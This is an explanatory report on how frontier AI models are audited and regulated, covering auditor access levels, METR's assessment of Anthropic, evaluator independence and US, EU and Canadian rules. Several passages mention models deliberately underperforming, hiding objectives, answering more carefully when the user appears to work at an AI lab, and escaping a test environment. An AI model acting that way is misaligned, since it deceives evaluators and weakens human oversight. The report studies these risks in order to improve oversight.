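An AAL-1 audit can show what a model does under standard tests, but it could miss knowledge that takes more skill to elicit. At AAL-2, access to the model's internals could help the auditor detect deliberate underperformance, though this access gave mixed results in the blind tests on models with planted secrets. Even an AAL-3 auditor could not produce a full list of what a dosing assistant knows.

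An auditor's access level matters most for finding out how the AI learned what it knows. An AAL-1 auditor has little more than the developer's description of the training. An AAL-2 auditor can check that description against samples of the data, and an AAL-3 auditor can check it against the whole training record, including the rewards. An investigator would have needed roughly AAL-3 access to trace ChatGPT's goblins to their source without OpenAI's help. AAL-4 access would give the auditor more confidence that the developer had not falsified the record.

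Access to the company matters less for checking a model against the facts. A hospital pharmacy needs only ordinary queries to compare an assistant's cefepime doses with drug labels and blood tests, and the developer has no inside information about the right dose. An AAL-2 audit could confirm that the version used for patients is the one the pharmacy tested, and AAL-3 monitoring could detect later drift.

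### What access reveals and what it can leak

Developers often restrict access to their models because a leak could be very damaging, but this leaves evaluators without information they need. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to make this trade-off easier to discuss. Their study for RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and was supported by Google. It covers only models whose weights are private.

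They built a matrix that sets six types of access, ranging from queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended

Each combination gets an indicative severity rating, which helps a developer choose precautions for the access it grants instead of refusing all access. The table below is a simpler comparison that covers the documents and staff that Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have access to. Its pairings are illustrative and do not reproduce the ratings in the matrix.

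| Access | What it can reveal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Abilities, error rates, variation between answers | A thief uses the evaluator's login, or a rival trains a copy on the answers |
| Weights and activations | Signs of concealed knowledge or of test recognition | Someone steals the whole model |
| Training data and rewards | The likely source of a fault, and whether the developer's records are accurate | Private data leaks, or rivals learn the recipe |
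| Internal documents | Past incidents, and what managers knew when they approved a release | Business plans or security weaknesses leak |
| Staff | How people really make decisions, and where to look in the documents | Staff reveal secrets, or auditors become too friendly to criticise |

Being able to question staff may be the most useful kind of access for an auditor. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, told *Scientific American* that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He was exaggerating, since software can search a million documents, but an engineer can explain in a minute why a dataset has three versions.

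Evaluators are also at risk of leaks. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit. The key worked only for public models; the theft of a key to an unreleased model could have been much more serious. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

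Companies negotiating a merger already protect confidential files with "clean rooms", where a few people can study the files without passing them to colleagues who might misuse them. Brundage and colleagues also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep the evaluator from seeing the developer's model and the developer from seeing the evaluator's tests. So far, the trial has covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

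### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In late 2026, METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. If models help build their successors, new abilities could arrive faster than outsiders can test them. Anthropic had already reported that Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Those figures don't measure how quickly the models improve.

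From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the assessment probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It used interviews and internal records, as an AAL-2 assessment would, but it did not test the models directly and covered only one subject.

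The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (rise per month since October 2025) / (rise per month before)

The result was 1.9, so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could start using it. An outsider who knew only the public launch dates would have missed some of the newest models and dated others too late.

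The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions, such as about how the difficulty of the test questions varies, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

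Most of the team estimated "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, and added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This judgement also drew on evidence the public can't see. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a subjective estimate, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

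The interviews suggested how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give these estimates little weight, because a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

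METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The numbers are almost the same, but the public wording left out how unsure Anthropic was about whether the true figure was above or below two.

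In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a reader can check after the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

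| METR's finding | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast | The trend for public models, but not the internal scores and dates |
| Growth in computing power is not the cause | Very little, because the internal figures are commercially sensitive |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether the published reasons are sensible, but not all the evidence behind them |
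| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |
| The August report understated the uncertainty | The public wording, but the private wording only as METR reports it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump in early 2026 followed by the old rate of progress. That reading no longer fits when unreleased models are included, so the most important data points are ones that outsiders can't verify.

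METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. But in both cases it agreed that the risk was low, and a good record can't show that a particular estimate is right. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But as with training data, it is a weaker argument against letting a second auditor inspect the details confidentially than against publishing them. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report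 to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and let an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version.

Financial auditors don't publish most of their evidence either, and investors still rely on their opinions, but accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because the science is so young. Companies seldom make standard claims that someone could prove false, and researchers have no settled methods for testing them. Cotra works at METR, so this is partly a criticism of Cotra's own field. If Cotra is right, researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can write a standard, and heavy redaction slows that down. The objection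 is weaker for an AI's answers about drug doses, because a pharmacist already knows how to check them.

### Evaluators inside companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Anthropic may still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it may not remove a finding merely because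 it is unfavourable.

An evaluator who works inside the company can follow up a puzzling log entry the same afternoon, but finds it harder to stay detached. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and then have to criticise people who have become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". A company could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators and having a second team based elsewhere review their conclusions.

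Models may also treat insiders differently. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the user, while newer ones no longer do so visibly. An evaluator who tests a model through a company account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Repeating some tests through an ordinary customer account would show whether this happens.

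### Government institutes and AVERI

Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, and that it publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. The Center has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and since 2025 its mandate has emphasised national security, including the risk of backdoors in rival countries' systems.

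Government institutes can draw on secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks that private auditors lack, and they don't rely on fees from developers. But a voluntary agreement still depends on the developer's cooperation, and a government may prefer not to publish what it finds. The institutes also work with private evaluators. METR lists the UK institute as a partner and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

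AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works mainly on how audits should be done. Miles Brundage and several others who developed the assurance levels belong to it. In December 2025 it helped found the AI Evaluator Forum with METR, Transluce, SecureBio and four other organisations. Under the forum's first standard, AEF-1, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators should choose their own methods and must disclose conflicts of interest. A shared standard makes it harder for a company to shop around for the most lenient terms, but only if evaluators refuse work that doesn't meet it.

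### Who pays and who chooses

METR's refusal of payment removes one source of bias but not all of them. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may lose access to its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this pressure can soften criticism even when the evaluator is unpaid. Anthropic also chose its evaluators, so a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether it would have invited a harsher one.

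Financial auditing has struggled with the same problem for decades. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and rules limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client. Common warning levels are 10% and 15%. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set standards, inspect audits and punish bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. But they also say that financial audits had often become a formality before the 2008 financial crisis, six years after the board was created. Oversight evidently doesn't stop auditors from being influenced by the companies that pay them.

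They therefore suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, although there is little evidence yet on which arrangement works best. An insurer has good reason to want accurate answers about harms it may have to pay for, but much less reason to care about harms spread thinly across many people, which liability also tends to miss. A levy could fund audits of both kinds of harm, but someone would still have to decide which auditor gets the money.

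Under international standards for financial audits, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. METR's case was different because it saw the evidence but could not publish it. Stating such limits prominently would still help readers.

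### Too few people and too narrow a scope

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR's assessment of one subject at one company took about 27 person-weeks. If ten companies each had ten such assessments twice a year, the work would occupy about 120 people. The field perhaps has enough people for this, but many of them do research instead of audits, and few have the right mix of skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, bringing in large professional firms and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. They think the field could cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest.

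A sound audit can also reassure people about something it did not examine. METR's assessment does not cover cefepime, so a hospital that bought a dosing assistant because "METR audits Anthropic" would have misunderstood the assessment. Similarly, a clean financial audit means that a company's accounts follow the rules, not that the company is a good investment.

Even when it is clear what an audit covers, the result depends on the standard the auditor applies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group. They were using different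 definitions of fairness, and an audit that reported only "fair" or "unfair" would have hidden the disagreement. Brundage and colleagues ask for every report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level and reasoning. Hospital staff who read such a report carefully could at least see that nobody had checked the doses.

### Whether auditors are keeping pace

In September 2026, Krywko largely answered no, because AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them and there was no standard for a rigorous audit. Auditors have gained more access since then. In May, METR was reviewing a company's written argument, and by October it had staff in the company's offices. Evaluation methods have improved less. For example, auditors still cannot reliably rule out a hidden objective.

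Frequent releases make some audit findings out of date sooner than others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR published its assessment. A finding about the previous model's errors would have needed immediate retesting, but a finding about how fast the company improves its models did not expire with that release. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a thorough review of management and security once or twice a year, an extra check after each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour. A hospital could do some of this monitoring itself by running the same cefepime cases through the model every night and alerting a pharmacist whenever the doses change.

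## Rules that make release depend on an answer

A hospital that runs the same cefepime cases every night may catch a bad update, but only after the developer has installed it. Regulators can require the check before installation. The FDA already does this for some medical software, and bank regulators expect banks to test many of the models they use. Newer AI laws mostly address whether an advanced model could cause a catastrophe, so few of them would require anyone to check a drug dose.

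### Change plans for medical devices

The maker of a medical device usually has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrained its software every few months would have to apply repeatedly. To avoid this, the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

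According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For a dosing assistant, it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | Retraining on new labels and studies for antibiotics the assistant already covers |
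| Changes not allowed | New kinds of drug, or advice about children |
| Data | Test cases from hospitals whose records never enter the training data |
| Test | At least 380 of 400 new adult cases within the reference range, with separate results for dialysis patients |
| If a version fails | The old version stays in use while the developer records and investigates the failure |
| Possible harm | Learning new doses for one drug could make the doses for another worse |

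If the FDA changed an antibiotic's label, the developer could retrain the assistant, test it and release the new version under the plan. To add advice about children, the developer would need to submit a new application.

The rule for failed versions matters because repeated attempts can let an inadequate version pass by luck. The plan requires 95% of the test doses to be within range. A version that gets only 93% right in the long run would still have about a 7% chance of passing, through a lucky choice of cases. If the developer tried ten such versions, each on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be about half. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require a better result after each failure, and the FDA should see the failures as well as the passes.

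A plan like this checks whether the assistant's doses are correct. It also requires the developer to describe the data and the retraining, which covers part of how the assistant learned. It partly answers Patel's objection that a single check loses its meaning when a model keeps changing. The FDA can refuse the first release, but afterwards the developer runs the tests itself.

Many assistants may never go through this process, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. That condition is hard to apply to a language model. A doctor who reviewed Claude's plausible explanation for the toddler on dialysis might have wrongly believed they could judge the advice.

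### Model-risk rules for banks

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on managing such models in a letter known as SR 11-7, which they replaced in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts: examining the model's design, assumptions and data; comparing its outputs with what happened; and monitoring it as customers and markets change.

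Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers, or 2%, will default, and 290 do. If the defaults were independent, chance alone would usually produce a difference of fewer than 30, so the reviewers would look for a fault in the model or a change in the economy. The comparison leaves out the applicants the bank turned down, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid.

The guidance also says that reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They normally validate a model before its first use, but if the bank needs it urgently, staff can start using it earlier with tighter limits or closer monitoring. When a bank buys a model, the seller may withhold the code or training data, but the bank should still learn what it can about the design and check the results. A hospital that buys a dosing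 assistant is in much the same position.

A footnote, however, excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that estimates the chance of default. It does not cover a chatbot that reads loan applications and recommends decisions, so the bank has to rely on its own rules for the chatbot.

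The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The exclusion of generative AI may be temporary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)).

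Canada's financial regulator has taken a broader approach with Guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI. Institutions will have to keep a list of their models, rate the risk of each, and have each reviewed by people who did not build it. In July, Friesen wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (2026) that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare. Institutions that use a general-purpose model will probably have to rely mostly on testing its results, because developers publish so little about its training.

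In both countries, the institution decides whether to use a model. The regulator does not approve each one beforehand.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, document how they trained and tested the models, and give the AI Office that documentation on request. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning its effects could spread widely through society. The developer must then test it with methods that include deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

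These duties cover much of how a model learned, at least for a regulator that asks to see the documents. They cover what a model knows mainly where its abilities are dangerous, and they do not set a general standard of factual accuracy. A developer does not need approval before release, but the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model, and the Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

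The Act applies less clearly to models that a company uses only in-house. Under its recitals, which guide its interpretation, a model is generally exempt from these duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If a European company used a new model internally for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the Act might not apply while staff used the model only for research. The exemption would be less certain if the model also wrote essential code for a product already on sale.

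The Act has separate duties for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, and for AI in some products that already need safety approval. Developers of these systems must use training data that is relevant and as free of errors as possible, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy. They must assess the system against these requirements before selling it, and for some products an outside body must take part in the assessment. The Act also has its own version of a change plan, under which a system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes the developer specified in the original one.

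For a particular use, these duties come closest to requiring answers to all three questions, but they do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A dosing assistant sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Until then, the EU's existing rules for medical devices apply.

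### California's SB 53

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. The state receives reports of serious safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, so these models get more attention than under the EU Act.

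The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it happens in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack. This definition excludes harm spread over many small incidents, such as an AI assistant causing one patient overdose a week.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have much of the expertise, so they choose their own methods and disclose their evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The evidence is supposed to help lawmakers write better rules. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but waiting may leave people unprotected. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

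So far, California has done more to require disclosures than to verify them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but it cannot block a release over poor evidence. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its evaluators and make sure it is told enough about serious incidents.

California may go further. In November 2026 the governor's office recommended mandatory standards, independent testing from training through deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, reports that the governor-elect has promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January. The state has also recently passed laws to create independent verification organisations and a register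 of AI auditors.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but members have put forward three major proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would require the least. In July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original version, a bipartisan bill to replace differing state rules with national ones. It included independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. The Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it without the formal support of its original Republican sponsor. The new version has no binding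 federal safety standards, and independent organisations rather than government staff would verify the companies' work.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would also use independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. They report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

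The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the public or the company's own staff could use it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable when a model took an unintended action that harmed someone else. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

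*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, the proposal's Republican backer, arguing that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. If Anthropic kept to the pace of its last two Claude Fable releases, it would release seven or eight more versions before the main rules applied.

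All three proposals mainly address what a deployed AI knows, and they cover only dangerous knowledge and abilities. Evaluators inside a company might learn a good deal about how it trained a model, but that would not oblige anyone to trace a harmful trait to its cause. None is designed to check everyday facts such as drug doses, although a regulator with broad powers could add some accuracy tests.

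Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to improve the chances of a bill, even if the White House is unenthusiastic about it.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Companies are also trying to shape these laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself without people, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Checks would take place during development as well as before release. Like the proposals in Congress, the plan is mainly about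 dangerous abilities.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The worry here is that Anthropic could help write rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. Amodei had already acknowledged such accusations in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

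Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the company from the other side. A draft bill Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. Hashim considers it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and suspects that it put the company's business interests first. The draft might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Both criticisms could be right, since a company can favour rules that burden its competitors but barely restrict its own products.

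The November plan would restrict Anthropic more than a duty to publish reports would. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, but if every leading company had to slow down equally, the one in front would keep its lead. Congress can judge the plan by who would write the standards, who would choose the evaluators, and whether Anthropic could fail an evaluation, without deciding whether Amodei means well.

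### Small developers, foreign rivals and open models

Sacks's accusation is partly about cost. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost a company with $2 million in annual revenue 15% to 30% of that revenue, but would cost a company at the revenue threshold for SB 53's main duties only about 0.1%. Lawmakers have responded by exempting small developers or asking less of them. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, defended it by saying it was aimed at only a "handful of companies".

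Size is a reasonable guide to who can build the most powerful models, but it doesn't reliably show whose model could give a patient the wrong dose. A five-person company could adapt an openly available model for hospitals and stay below every threshold in these AI laws. Medical regulation avoids this problem because its rules depend on how a product is used. If there were a public standard for dosing assistants, the small company would have to pay to run the test but wouldn't have to pay to write one.

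Another objection is that strict rules help competitors in countries that don't have them. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a complete pause, which he fears would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Rules on sales are less of a problem because they can apply to everyone in the same market. For example, a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe also has to follow the AI Act. But rules on sales can't cover a foreign army or a laboratory that never sells its model.

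The damage also depends on whether the check blocks only public release or internal use too. If every public release waits six weeks, a company's lead over foreign rivals in public products shrinks by six weeks in total, however many models it releases, because its researchers can keep working in the meantime. But if the check also blocks internal use, and the company needs each model to help build the next, the delays add up. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use and the waiting period in Amodei's plan could both have this effect. They are also the measures most likely to catch a danger that appears before release, so lawmakers can't get that protection without some loss of speed.

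Open-weight models are harder to regulate after release. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and neither a recall nor a shutdown order would reach them all. A government could make a model harder to find by telling the large hosting sites to remove it, but existing copies would remain. Regulators therefore have to rely more on the check before release. That check should test for severe harm both in the published version and after further training, because users can train the safeguards away.

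Supporters of open models can reply that openness provides evidence. Outsiders can study the weights, and a hospital can keep using the exact version it tested. The EU Act reflects some of this reasoning by exempting openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. A fair rule could set strict requirements for abilities that would make a published model dangerous and lighter ones for the rest.

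### When paperwork replaces an answer

A company can also fill in the required form without disclosing much, as OpenAI did in its summary of its training data. More detailed forms might help, but they could also lead to longer documents that are just as vague. A better rule would require an auditable answer, such as the share of test doses within range, with the test cases attached.

Emergency powers can have the same weakness. Bureau of AI points out that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. It uses the term "paper control" for a shutdown order that nobody can carry out. A regulator could define some triggers in advance, such as a model escaping its test environment, and make companies practise a shutdown. Hospitals would need to practise too, because if the government halted the model behind a dosing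 assistant overnight, staff would need another way to work out doses by morning.

Tests can also become a formality if developers train their models on the test cases. An inspector can guard against this by keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly. This takes more work than reading a form, and it works best where the right answers are known, as with many drug doses. No inspector yet has a reliable test for hidden objectives, so a rule requiring developers to prove that a model has none would probably produce only paperwork.

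### The gaps between the rules

The medical and banking rules cover whether a model gets its facts right, but only for a particular use. The laws and proposals on frontier models apply whatever people use the model for, but they mainly concern catastrophic dangers. Neither group covers the accuracy of the answer when a doctor asks a free chatbot for a dose of cefepime. The chatbot's developer may have had to test whether the model can help build a weapon, but not whether it knows the dose.

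| Regime | What does it know? | How did it learn? | Does it agree with the facts? | Can a regulator stop its release or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | For the authorised use | Partly, through data and retraining methods | Yes, for the authorised use | Yes, before the first release or a change outside the plan |
| US bank guidance | For the bank's use, but not for generative AI | Partly, through design and data | Yes, by comparing outputs with outcomes | No advance approval; action possible against unsafe practices |
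| Canada's E-23, from May 2027 | For the institution's use | Partly, through independent review | Yes, through review and monitoring | No advance approval of each model |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Mainly dangerous abilities | Yes, in documents for the AI Office | No general test | Only after release |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | For the stated use | Yes, through rules on training data | Yes, for the stated use | Yes, if the system does not meet the requirements |
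| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Mainly dangerous abilities | Not as a main aim | Not as a main aim | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Mainly dangerous abilities | Not as a main aim | Not as a main aim | Yes, because release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Mainly dangerous abilities, including in-house | Perhaps, through evaluators inside the company | Not as a main aim | Yes, with tests before internal use too |
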